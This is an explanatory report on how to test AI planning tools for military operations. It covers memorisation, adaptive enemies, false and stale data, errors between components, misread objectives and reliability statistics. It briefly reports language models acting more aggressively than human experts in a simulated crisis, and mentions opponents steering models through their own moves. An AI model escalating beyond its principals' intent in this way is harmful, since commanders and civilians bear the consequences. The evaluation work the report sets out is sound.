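Language models learn from text that includes military manuals, campaign histories and published accounts of exercises. If a vendor bases its demonstration on the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, a model may produce a good plan because its training text contained dozens of accounts of what worked. The same model could do much worse on a campaign that nobody has fought.

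Evaluators can test for this by disguising the problem. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new tasks of eight kinds, such as moving packages by truck or stacking blocks. They gave the models each task twice, once with ordinary names and once with every name replaced by a random string. Both versions had the same logic, so a planner that works purely from the rules should do equally well on both. A separate program checked every plan.

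| Planner | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with disguised names | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planning software) | 234 | 234 | None |

Familiar words helped some models much more than others. A buyer who saw only the ordinary tasks would not have known that DeepSeek-R1 depended on those words far more than Gemini did.

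Despite the disguise, Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the eight kinds of task from their structure alone. This doesn't seem to have made much difference, because its total fell by seven both on those kinds (from 104 to 97) and on the others (from 141 to 134). Memory of similar tasks therefore can't explain most of Gemini's success.

Real wars are harder to disguise than block-stacking puzzles, so renaming the countries in an old exercise is probably not enough to keep a model from answering from memory. Li and colleagues discarded any scenario that a model could continue from memory. Their more rigorous statistical check requires access to a model's internal probabilities, so they could apply it only to open models, and the three highest scorers were all closed. A buyer can reduce this risk by writing a new scenario and keeping it from the vendor until the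 day of the test.

### An enemy who learns

Past scores predict future performance only while the enemy behaves as it did in the test. Suppose a planning tool sends a raid by a northern or a southern route each night, and the raid gets through only if the enemy is defending the other route. The tool chooses the north 80% of the time because it is shorter. In testing, the simulated enemy defends each route on half the nights, so half the raids succeed. A tool that divided its raids evenly between the routes would get the same score.

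In the war, the enemy notices the pattern after a week and defends the north every night. The tool's success rate falls to 20%, while the planner that divides its raids evenly still succeeds half the time. The software hasn't changed, and rerunning the old test would still give 50%.

In *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026) measured how a somewhat cleverer enemy affected the success of a program's plans. The program wrote one plan for a blue side in each of 50 invented scenarios, such as a maritime interdiction or an attack on air defences. Blue won 46 of the 50 simulated battles when the red side made a single random response, but 41 when red generated eight responses and picked the best. Blue's average advantage kept shrinking as red considered more options, up to the limit of 16.

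The experiment is small and used simple random planners instead of language models. Red also chose the response with the highest general quality score, which under the study's formula doesn't depend on blue's plan. The result therefore applies to an enemy who thinks harder, not to one who has studied the tool's habits and could presumably do more damage.

Experiments suggest that language models don't always use what they have worked out about an opponent. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), researchers asked models to predict an opponent's behaviour in repeated games, then compared each prediction with the model's move. In games with two possible actions, models could have improved their expected result in 8.5% of trials by playing the best reply to their own prediction. With three actions, the figure was 28.1%. A planning tool could likewise describe the enemy's pattern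 in its assessment and then recommend a course of action that ignores it. A staff officer can catch this by comparing the recommendation with the assessment.

An opponent may also be able to use its own moves to steer a model it doesn't control. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) found this in simple games with a fixed list of actions, but left open whether larger models are equally vulnerable. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) found that the best model depends on the game, and notes that it can keep changing when the opponent adapts. If the same holds for military planning, the tool that wins a vendor competition against a scripted enemy may not be the best one against a live enemy.

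### Decoys and false reports

The enemy can also falsify the information the planner relies on without interfering with the planner itself. If five of the strike planner's eight targets are inflatable decoy launchers, a planner that works properly will produce an excellent plan that includes strikes on five decoys. A test that scores plans against the target list would give that plan a perfect score.

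Fooling an AI system can take very little equipment. According to Business Insider, a team from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, spent six days with a group of Marines training a system to detect people. Eight Marines then tried to get close enough to touch it without being noticed. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked behind branches from a fir tree. WashU's *The AI Battlefield* (2023) says the Marines easily outwitted the system. The training had apparently included nobody who moved like that. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* says the system was part of DARPA's Squad X programme. All three accounts come from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*, so they are a single anecdote about a camera system much simpler than current models.

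Li and colleagues replaced some of the facts in each of their 136 planning problems with conflicting reports from sources that seemed credible. When they replaced 40%, Claude's score fell from 0.84 to 0.48. When they deleted 40% of the text instead, it scored 0.74. The two procedures weren't identical, but the gap suggests that false reports did much more harm than missing information. The models tended to pick one version arbitrarily and ignore the contradiction, whereas a good intelligence officer would ask which source had been right in the past.

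Some loss was unavoidable. If the true facts are gone and nothing in the text identifies the false ones, even a perfect planner will lose marks. A more useful test would plant clues, such as a satellite photograph that contradicts an agent's report, and check whether the tool finds them. (Attacks on the software itself, as opposed to the reports it reads, are a subject for red-teaming.)

### Missing, late and stale data

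Data can also be missing or out of date without enemy interference. If the maintenance feed goes down, the strike planner can detect that it has no report on aircraft seven. If the feed is six hours late, the planner still lists aircraft seven as ready, as it was at midnight, and assigns it to a target even if the aircraft has since broken down. Stale data are often more dangerous than missing data because they look normal. Some facts never reach the software, as may have happened with the weather in DASH-2.

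Li and colleagues' results suggest that a tool can tolerate small gaps in its information but deteriorate quickly as they grow. Claude scored 0.82 with 20% of the information missing and 0.74 with 40% missing, but only 0.52 with 60% missing. At that level, the models didn't consistently become more cautious or ask for more information. They often relied on whatever figures remained, such as the number of troops on each side. A demonstration with one or two missing reports would therefore make a tool seem more reliable than it is. The study also deleted sentences at random, whereas an enemy would try to cut off the most valuable sources first.

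A planner must also keep track of things it can't currently see. In *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026), 15 models played 54 matches of a simple war game on a partly hidden map. The game's software is private and each match used a new map, so the models could not rely much on memory. About 58% of their illegal moves (not of all their moves) came from mistakes about the hidden or changing state of the game. A similar mistake in war would be giving a unit an order based on a position it left an hour ago.

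Stale data seem to have contributed to one of the worst errors of the 2026 war with Iran. In late February a missile struck a school in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. US investigators considered American forces likely responsible. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises reporting on the causes by the Los Angeles Times and New York Times. The military had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database. People reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating the database, and the imagery was seven years old.

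AI's role in the strike is still unclear. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site, but as of October 2026 the Pentagon had not published its inquiry. The database would have shown a naval facility to any person or AI tool that relied on it.

### Errors that pass between components

The analyst at Minab got the facts right, but the information was lost between two systems. A planning tool made of several programs has many connections where this can happen. Suppose one program collects the fuel states of aircraft at a base in pounds and passes on the figure 20,000 for one of them. The next program reads the figure as kilograms, so it calculates with more than twice the fuel the aircraft has. A third then assigns a target from which the crew can't return, even though each program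 could pass its own test.

Uncertainty can also be lost as information passes from one step to the next. If an intelligence report says that a launcher has "possibly" moved and a summary leaves out "possibly", the program that matches weapons to targets treats the new location as fact. A second program that checks the plan won't help if it reads the same summary.

There is little direct evidence on how often this happens in planning tools, since the Air Force has released no viability figures for the chained tools in MASH. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) concluded that testing a single AI model is already difficult, and that combining models with a larger system will require entirely new test methods. It also noted that, for many AI models, theory gives little guidance on how they behave when their data are corrupted.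 This gap also applies inside the tool, because a program that receives faulty output from another is working with corrupted data.

Vidra and colleagues found a small example in their own benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule). It included a setting meant to change how each scenario was framed, but the software only stored the setting and never passed it to the part that wrote the plans. When they tested whether framing affected the plans, they measured a change of exactly zero, which a careless reader could have mistaken for perfect robustness. After they fixed the software, the plans did change.

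Testers can look for failures between the input and the final plan by changing one fact in the input and tracing it through each step. If they mark a runway as closed and the final plan still uses it, something in between has failed.

### A plan for the wrong objective

Before an operation, a commander usually states what it should achieve and why, so that subordinates can adapt if the plan fails. Armed forces call this the commander's intent. Suppose the commander wants to capture a port and land supplies there a week later. A tool that scores plans by the number of enemy positions destroyed may recommend bombing the cranes, because gun crews are sheltering beneath them. The plan would score well, but the operation would fail because the cranes were needed to unload the supplies.

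Even a reasonable measure can rank plans in the wrong order. Vidra and colleagues score a plan as 0.5 × effectiveness − 0.3 × cost − 0.2 × risk. The table shows the scores of two invented plans under these weights and under weights that a commander in a desperate position might prefer (0.7, 0.2 and 0.1).

| | Effectiveness | Cost | Risk | Score with the study's weights | Score with the commander's weights |
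| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bold plan | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.14 | **0.45** |
| Cautious plan | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | **0.17** | 0.38 |

The tool would recommend the cautious plan and the commander would want the bold one, even though the tool's facts about both plans match the commander's. In the study, adding military doctrine to the selection rule changed red's chosen response in 56% of scenarios. Vidra and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may be high for plans that experts would reject.

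A quality score can omit objectives such as staying within legal limits. Li and colleagues measured compliance with the law of war separately from the quality of the plans. Claude's recommendations complied in 92% of the cases where a legal constraint applied, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in 85%. The three models small enough to run on a laptop complied in 31% to 39%. The models seem to have failed to comply mainly because they did not identify the constraints. When the researchers had five models reason explicitly before answering, compliance rose by an average of 3.8 percentage points. A commander's unstated assumptions are probably even easier to miss, because unlike the law they are not written down.

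A model may also lean towards certain kinds of action. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were also very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. Those models are now old, so the result is a reason to test current models but may not describe them.

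*The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes testing AI planning tools like junior staff officers, by how well they interpret the commander's intent and handle ambiguity. Browne and Bailey also include agreement with the commander's goals among their five criteria for readiness. They accept that complete assurance is arguably impossible, and that tightly constraining a tool may make its plans less effective.

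### Do human planners cope any better?

People fail for many of the same reasons, as the battle managers did on unfamiliar problems in DASH-3. The soldiers in Bloomberg's comparison misidentified about one tank in six. At Minab, human reviewers had years to notice that a naval building had become a school.

AI systems can also adapt quickly, sometimes faster than an armed force can retrain its staff. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that Maven's software was not ready for Ukraine, snow or tanks in early 2022. The team gathered new satellite images, retrained the algorithms overnight and began to find the Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. But according to The Economist's review, long afterwards Maven was still producing ten false detections for every square kilometre it examined. A current language model can often take account of a new weapon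 or rule from a written briefing, without retraining.

General-purpose models have also become much better at unfamiliar planning problems. GPT-3.5 solved none of Corrêa and colleagues' tasks. GPT-4.1 solved 20 when the tasks used ordinary names and none when the names were disguised, while GPT-5 solved 205 with ordinary names and 152 with disguised ones. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini-3-flash, without help, averaged about 97% on four sets of planning problems, including disguised and deceptive ones. GPT-5.4 did much worse unaided, but solved every problem in three of the four sets when the researchers combined it with their planning method. Maven's trouble with snow is therefore weak evidence about how a current planning tool would cope with a new theatre.

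However, those planning problems had no opponent and gave the models complete and accurate information. Claude Opus 4.6, among the strongest models available in early 2026, lost more than 40% of its score when Li and colleagues gave it false reports. Newer models may do better. The study compared the models with one another but not with human planners, who might have lost just as much.

Experience in war hasn't settled the question either. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven's AI made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. This is a good reason to doubt the claims, but it doesn't show that people would have done better without the software in the same war.

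To find out which degrades less, researchers would have to give the same new problems to staffs working alone, staffs using the tool, and the tool alone. Each group would plan with complete data on some problems and with missing, late or false reports on others. The opposing force would study each group's earlier plans before responding, and the judges would not know which group had written each plan. CSIS recommends two parts of this design: comparing the same task with and without AI, and testing in degraded conditions.

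The group whose performance drops least with bad data may not be the best choice. Suppose staffs working alone produce acceptable plans 80% of the time with good data and 60% with bad data, while staffs using the tool manage 95% and 65%. The tool's users lose more (30 points against 20) but still do better with bad data. If the tool's users managed only 55% with bad data, staffs working alone would be the better choice in war, and a buyer who relied on a demonstration with good data would have chosen wrongly.

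## How many trials does it take to show that a tool is reliable?

A tester who wants 95% confidence that a planning tool is at least 97% reliable needs 99 independent trials without a failure. Showing 99.9% reliability with the same confidence takes 2,995. These are minimums. Any failure raises the number required, and plans that share a scenario provide much less evidence than the same number of independent trials. The worked examples below use invented figures unless they name a source.

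### Trials without a failure

Suppose the strike planner produces an acceptable plan with probability R, and that trials are independent. The chance that n trials all succeed is R^n. If R were 97%, 99 trials would all succeed slightly less than 5% of the time (0.97^99 ≈ 0.049), and less often if R were lower. A tester who sees 99 successes in a row can therefore rule out any reliability below 97% with 95% confidence. In general, showing with 95% confidence that reliability is at least R takes n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(R) trials with no failures.

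| Reliability to show | Trials needed, with no failures |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 29 |
| 97% | 99 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

For 95% confidence, the number of trials a tool must pass without a failure is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate the buyer can tolerate, so a limit of 3% takes about 100 trials. A short demonstration with five successes in five attempts establishes, at the same confidence, only that the tool's reliability is above about 55%.

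A buyer who accepts less confidence needs fewer trials. ReliaWiki's *Non-Parametric Binomial Test Design Example* applies the same equation to 80% reliability at 90% confidence and gets 11 trials. For the strike planner, lowering confidence from 95% to 80% would cut the number of trials from 99 to 53, but a tool exactly at the limit would then pass one time in five.

The rule can also reject good tools. A planner that is 99% reliable, well above the required 97%, would complete 99 trials without a failure only 37% of the time. Testers can reduce this risk by allowing one or two failures and running more trials. All three plans in the table give 95% confidence that the tool is at least 97% reliable.

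| Failures allowed | Trials | Chance that a 99% reliable tool passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99 | 37% |
| 1 | 157 | 53% |
| 2 | 208 | 65% |

### How precise is "97%"?

A tool that succeeds in 97 of 100 independent trials has a 95% confidence interval of about 91.5% to 99.4%. With 33 successes in 34 trials, the interval is about 85% to 99.9%, and with 970 in 1,000 it is 95.7% to 98.0%. A press release could report all three results as 97%, and the 97% figure for the best tool in DASH-3 might reflect any of them.

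The comparison with people is less sensitive to sample size. If the humans' 48% in DASH-3 came from only 12 viable options out of 25, their interval would be about 28% to 69%, still entirely below the tool's interval at 33 out of 34. So a small sample alone would not overturn the finding that the tool beat those people at that task. But the tool could still fail as rarely as once in a thousand plans or as often as once in seven.

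These intervals come from an exact method. The usual textbook formula, which approximates the results with a bell curve, is unreliable on small tests. For 33 successes in 34 it gives an upper limit of 103%, and for 34 in 34 it gives an interval of zero width, as if the tool could never fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) checked the formula on simulated data in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, and consider the exact method's intervals a little too wide. For 97 in 100 the Wilson interval is 91.5% to 99.0%, so the choice of method makes little difference there.

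### Many plans from one scenario

All these calculations assume independent trials. If the strike planner misreads the tanker schedule for one scenario and then writes ten plans for it, all ten may fail for that reason, and the tester will have learned about only one mistake.

A standard correction gives the number of independent trials that would carry the same information:

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

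Here n is the total number of plans, m is the number per scenario, and r is the correlation between the results of plans from the same scenario. Each plan counts as a separate trial if r is 0, but all the plans from a scenario count as only one trial if r is 1. The table uses r = 0.5.

| Scenarios | Plans per scenario | Total plans | Effective trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
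| 50 | 2 | 100 | 67 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 18 |
| 20 | 300 | 6,000 | 40 |

The last row has roughly the proportions of the hour-long run in DASH-2. Nobody has published the correlation, so the 40 is only an illustration. But the formula's result can't exceed the number of scenarios divided by r. With 20 scenarios and r = 0.5, even a million plans would be worth no more than 40 trials. Producing more plans takes very little effort, while writing more scenarios takes staff time, so testers may be tempted to add plans when adding scenarios would be more useful.

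Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages made the margin of error 3.05 times as wide, so the test was only as precise as one with about 1,000 independent questions.

In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three language models read hazard statements for nine chemicals, ten times each. On the seven harder chemicals, Gemini-2.5-Flash failed 7 of 69 runs, all on the same chemical. If the runs were independent, the failure rate would lie between about 4% and 20%. Counted by chemical, Gemini failed one case in seven, and the interval widens to between under 1% and 58%.

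Repeating a scenario is still worthwhile because language models can give different answers to the same question. The paper on the statistical package *evalci* (2026) notes that results from two tests of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) runs each task several times and scores consistency separately from accuracy. Its consistency score for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A planner that succeeds half the time on every scenario scores 0 for consistency, while one that always succeeds on half the scenarios and always fails on the rest scores 1, though both are 50% accurate. The consistent planner is probably the better choice, since its users can learn which scenarios not to use it for.

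Repeating trials on the same scenarios measures a tool's performance on those scenarios more precisely, but does much less to predict its performance on others. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. An armed force needs to know the second, which has a larger margin of error, because the scenarios it faces in war will differ from those in the test.

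### The best of several tools

The highest score in a competition reflects luck as well as quality. Suppose seven tools are each 85% reliable, and each writes 20 independent plans. Each tool has about an 18% chance of scoring 95% or more, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.824^7, or about 74%. The winner scores about 95% on average, ten points above its true reliability, by luck alone. With 200 plans per tool, the winner would average about 88%.

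Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this inflation at between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points for the top position on 14 public benchmarks. Their estimate for a set of 500 programming tasks was 0.9 points, and 7 of the 13 new records on that benchmark in 2025 beat the previous record by less than that. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so a contest with 20 plans has five times as much random error as one with 500.

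The seven equal tools are an extreme case. If one tool is much better than the others, it will usually win on merit and its score will need little correction. The DASH-3 winner may have been such a tool, but outsiders can't tell without the other six scores. An easy remedy is to choose the winner on one set of scenarios and publish its score on another. Xu and colleagues did this to check their method, using half the tasks to rank the models and the other half to rescore them. Without a correction, the top score was off by an average of 2.38 points.

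### Weighting results by expected use

Any tool's overall reliability depends on the mix of cases it faces, as the strike planner's does in an exercise and in a war. A tool that succeeds on 97% of routine cases and 60% of novel ones is about 95% reliable if 5% of cases are novel, and about 82% reliable if 40% are. Each increase of ten percentage points in the share of novel cases lowers overall reliability by 3.7 points.

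Reliability engineers call the expected mix of cases the operational profile. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model's reliability as the probability of no failures over a stated number of future tasks drawn from that profile. This definition rightly makes the difference between the two mixes look larger. Over ten tasks, the tool above has a 61% chance of no failures in the first mix and a 14% chance in the second. The method assumes that each task starts in a fresh session. A planning tool that retains orders from earlier sessions breaks this assumption, because one error can carry over into later tasks.

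Nobody knows what mix of cases the next war will bring, so testers should publish the success rate for each kind of case and let commanders apply whatever mix seems likely. Testers also need enough trials of each kind to estimate its rate usefully. If they copy a peacetime mix, only 5 of 100 trials will involve novel cases, and three successes in five give an interval of about 15% to 95%. If they use 50 novel cases and see 30 successes, the interval narrows to about 45% to 74%. They can then weight the results to reflect the expected mix.

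### Chains of steps and backup copies

If a plan needs ten steps, each with a 97% success rate, and the errors are independent, the whole plan succeeds about 74% of the time (0.97^10). Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, warn against multiplying component reliabilities like this without evidence of independence. The plan would succeed 97% of the time if every step failed on the same 3% of missions, but only 70% of the time if no two steps ever failed on the same mission. So 74% is close to the worst case, and errors that cluster on a few hard missions make the plan more reliable than independent errors would. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) makes this argument formally.

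Clustering has the opposite effect when a second copy of the model checks the first. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) found that two copies of one model failed together on 90% of the missions where either failed. If each copy misses 3% of errors, that overlap means both would miss the same error about 2.8% of the time, compared with 0.09% if they failed independently. The second copy would add almost nothing. Using a different model as the checker reduced the overlap significantly. Once the models differed, using a different vendor as well made no significant difference.

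Tunctürk and colleagues also tried a majority vote among their three models. On the harder chemicals, the weakest model failed 30 of 70 runs, the best failed none, and the vote failed once. Voting was much more reliable than using the weakest model alone, but using the best model alone would have worked at least as well.

### How testers get more from few trials

Operational testers may have access to a headquarters for only two weeks, so they cannot run 2,995 trials. They can do several things to learn more from a small number of trials.

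#### Designed experiments

Suppose six conditions might affect the strike planner's performance: damaged data, bad weather, a broken network, a long target list, an inexperienced crew and an active enemy. Each is either present or absent, so there are 64 combinations. A fractional factorial design tests only 16 of them, chosen so that each condition is present in eight and absent in eight, and each of the other five appears equally often in both groups. The tester can compare the eight trials with damaged data against the eight without, and reuse the same 16 results for the other five comparisons.

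With these 16 combinations, the tester cannot separate some joint effects. For example, the same result could mean that damaged data do more harm in bad weather or that a broken network does more harm with a long target list. Comparing eight plans with eight others will also reveal only very large differences, so the tester should run several scenarios in each combination. In an older study, a National Academies panel found some good designs of this kind in US operational tests, but no evidence of a methodical approach to planning them.

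#### Combinatorial coverage

If the aim is to find failures rather than measure effects, even fewer scenarios can be useful. The six conditions have 60 pairs of settings, such as "damaged data, good weather", and six well-chosen scenarios can include all 60. A planner that always fails on one pair will then fail at least once, though six scenarios can't establish its success rate.

Testers can also use coverage to compare a test with real use. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines a score for the share of combinations in one set of data that are missing from another. If an exercise produced 60 pairs and the test had included only 45 of them, the score would be 0.25, and the tester could try the 15 missing pairs next. Coverage of the training data is weaker evidence. In a pilot study, Lanus, Lee and colleagues found that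 adding more data may not correct the effects of uneven coverage (*Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*, 2025).

#### Sequential tests

A tester can also stop as soon as the result is clear. Suppose the buyer wants at most about a 5% risk of rejecting a tool that is 97% reliable, and the same risk of accepting one that is only 85% reliable. A fixed-length test would need 59 trials, with up to four failures allowed. In a sequential test, the tester keeps a running score in which one failure cancels about 12 successes. The tool passes after 23 straight successes, or after 36 trials if it has failed once. It fails if it has two failures in the first four trials or three in the first 17.

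A tool that is 97% reliable has about an even chance of finishing the test in 23 trials, but with bad luck it could need more than 59. A defence reliability manual, SaRS's *Reliability Demonstration Plans*, describes the same trade-off: the maximum length goes up, but the expected length goes down for good equipment. Slides from NDIA argue for bringing such plans back into US military testing, since they save the most when a system is far above or far below its requirement. Passing this test rules out a reliability of 85% but doesn't prove 97%. The tester must also fix the stopping rule beforehand, because a vendor who can stop at any time will eventually reach a point where the score looks good.

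#### Giving every tool the same scenarios

Miller recommends comparing two models question by question instead of by their averages. If both tools face the same scenarios, a hard scenario lowers both scores, so the difference between them varies less. If the scores are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the difference, as doubling the number of scenarios would. The method requires no extra scenarios, and it works equally well for comparing a staff's performance with and without the tool, provided the staff doesn't see the same problem twice.

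#### Pooling simulated and live evidence

Bayesian methods let a tester start from earlier evidence and update it with new trials. In an example from *Reliability Test Planning Guidance 3.0*, published by the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), a conventional test that allows one failure requires 7,780 miles of driving. Using earlier data cuts this to 2,940 miles, with the same 10% risk of accepting a bad system. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) similarly proposes combining results from models and tests of differing realism, partly because live military tests of AI have such small samples.

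Because simulated trials are cheap, they can outnumber live trials and dominate the combined result. Suppose the strike planner succeeds in 190 of 200 simulated trials but only 30 of 40 live ones. Adding them together gives 220 out of 240, or 92%. If each simulated trial counts for a tenth of a live one, the result is 49 out of 60, or 82%. The live trials alone give 75%. The right weight depends on how well the simulation matches reality, so the tester can't choose among these figures by arithmetic alone. When live and simulated results differ this much, the tester should find out why before pooling them.

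### Conditions outside the sample

Trials cannot establish how reliable a tool is in conditions they did not include, however many are run. A tester can only set upper and lower limits on its overall reliability. If the tool is 97% reliable in the conditions tested, and 10% of wartime cases involve other conditions, its overall reliability could be anywhere from 87% (if it fails all the new cases) to 97% (if it handles them all). Running another thousand trials in the original conditions would not narrow that ten-point range.

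Changing the tool also weakens the old evidence, and Pan and colleagues want the affected parts retested after any change. If the vendor replaces the language model after 80 successful trials, the tester may still count those trials as evidence, but must give them less weight and justify the size of the reduction.

Reliability is harder to establish when an opponent adapts to the tool's plans, because the opponent then chooses which situations the tool faces. Planners should therefore use the tool's lowest success rate against any tactic tested rather than its average, though even that rate will be too high if the enemy invents a more effective tactic. Testers can report the tool's worst result against a capable opposing force and how long that force had to study the tool, but they can't justify a confidence level for its performance against a different opponent.

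## How does the intended use determine what must be tested?

The number of trials a tool needs depends on how reliable it must be, which depends on what a staff will do with its output. A language model that gets one answer in thirty wrong may be good enough for looking up doctrine but far too unreliable for proposing strikes. An armed force should therefore approve a tool for a stated use, after working out what harm errors in that use would cause. Unsourced figures in the worked examples are again invented.

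### Approving a use instead of a model

Nobody can test everything an officer might ask a language model to do. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains that comprehensive testing no longer works for many AI components because their outputs are unpredictable, small changes in the input can alter those outputs, and developers change the systems quickly. The same factors make it hard to generalise from one test to another, so a tool's success in planning supply convoys is weak evidence that it will plan strikes well. The guidebook recommends involving testers early enough to influence the "concept of employment", the description of how a force will use the system. It leaves problems specific to generative AI, which includes language models, to later editions.

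*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) argues that existing benchmarks suit commercial applications but are a poor guide to military planning, where a problem rarely has a single correct answer. It also warns of "deployment bias", roughly the harm that comes from using a system in ways that don't match its purpose. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) treats decision support as a military use with its own risks, including excessive trust in the software's advice and more harm to civilians.

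Some properties of the model carry over between uses, such as whether it runs on a classified network or how often it gives different answers to the same question. Testers can measure these once, but they still have to test how well the model does each job.

### A use-case assessment in eight steps

A use-case assessment sets out what the tool may do in one specific use, what harm its errors would cause and what testers must check. The assessment below covers using the strike planner to propose options for the next day's strikes.

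1. Name the task and the decision it informs. The planner proposes three ways of pairing aircraft with targets, and the commander picks one. The planner may not add targets to the list.
2. Describe the users and operating conditions. Two trained officers use the planner on a night shift, in one theatre, with maintenance data less than an hour old and an enemy who jams radio links.
3. List the possible errors. Officers who have done the job by hand are a good source, and so are the failures seen in demonstrations.
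4. For each error, estimate the harm, whether the force could reverse it, and whether anyone would notice in time.
5. Compare the time needed for checking with the time available. If an option takes 12 minutes to check and the officers have half an hour, they can check only two of the three. The headquarters must then ask for fewer options or start earlier.
6. Choose a fallback. The officers might plan by hand, which takes four hours and requires people who have practised recently. If nobody has, a broken planner stops the work altogether.
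7. Set the evidence and the threshold before testing starts, so that a disappointing score can't lower the standard.
8. List the conditions that withdraw approval, such as a new version of the model, a new theatre, stale data or more than an agreed number of serious errors in a month. A named officer needs the authority to stop using the planner and the records to know when.

The fourth step usually takes the most thought. The table applies it to four errors.

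| Possible error | Harm | Can the force reverse it? | Would the checking officer notice? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assigns an aircraft that is under repair | A late or cancelled strike | Usually, with a spare aircraft | Yes, if the maintenance log is current |
| Picks an infrared weapon for a target under cloud | A wasted flight and a crew put at risk | It can repeat the strike, but not replace a lost crew | Only with a forecast and knowledge of the weapon |
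| Proposes a strike on a listed building that civilians now use | Civilian deaths | No | Probably not, if the officer checks the same database |
| Leaves out the best option | A worse plan | Until the commander issues the order | Rarely, because nothing on the screen is wrong |

The repair error may well be the most common of the four, and a demonstration audience would spot it at once. The outdated building error is much rarer, but it deserves more of the testers' time because the harm is permanent and the normal check would miss it. They could test for it by planting an outdated entry alongside a recent photograph that contradicts it.

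### How mission risk sets the depth of testing

In a mission-based risk assessment, the assessor lists the tasks the mission depends on, finds those that involve the tool, and estimates what the mission would lose if the tool gave a bad answer or none. A fault that delays every plan by an hour might not matter to a headquarters preparing for next month, but it could ruin an air defence that has ten minutes to react.

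The estimate can be turned into a threshold. Let f be the share of outputs with a serious error, and c the share of those errors that the staff catch. The share that gets through is f × (1 − c). If the mission can tolerate at most t getting through, the tool must satisfy

f ≤ t / (1 − c)

The value of t depends partly on how often the force will use the tool. Suppose one proposed strike in 1,000 contains a serious error that nobody catches. Over a campaign of 200 strikes, the chance of at least one such error is about 18% if the errors are independent. With an error rate of one in 100, the chance is about 87%. The commander has to decide whether 18% is acceptable, given the risks of planning by hand.

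The depth of testing should rise with the risk. For a low-risk use, a few dozen old cases scored by experienced staff may be enough. If the use affects plans, the force should compare staffs working with and without the tool. If an error could kill people, the force should add independent scorers, damaged data, a live opposing force and a red team. When nobody knows how often a serious error occurs, the assessor should assume it is common until tests show otherwise.

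A plain success rate can hide how serious a tool's errors are. A tool that slightly misjudges fuel in three of 100 plans gets the same score as one that proposes bombing a hospital in three of 100. *MA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for operational planning, gives commanders a score that weights errors by severity and includes a veto. A threshold for strike planning could similarly limit the weighted total and list a few errors that would fail the tool outright.

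### One language model, three uses

Suppose a headquarters wants the same language model to summarise doctrine, criticise plans written by the staff, and propose strike options.

| | Summarising doctrine | Criticising a human plan | Proposing strike options |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision it informs | How an officer applies a procedure | Whether the staff revises the plan | Which targets to strike, and how |
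| Most worrying error | Leaves out an exception to a rule | Misses a flaw and reassures the staff | Proposes an unlawful or unworkable strike |
| Can the force reverse it? | Usually | Until the operation starts | Often not |
| Human check | Read the cited passage | The staff's own review | Check each option against separate data |
| Fallback | Read the manual | Review the plan without the tool | Plan by hand |
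| Threshold | At most 10% of summaries contain a serious error | Staff with the tool find more planted flaws than staff without it | At most 1% of options contain a serious error |
| Main test | Questions with known answers, including superseded manuals | Plans with planted flaws, and sound plans to count false alarms | A field test with bad data and an active enemy |
| Approval ends if | The doctrine library is out of date | Officers stop doing their own review | The model, theatre or data source changes |

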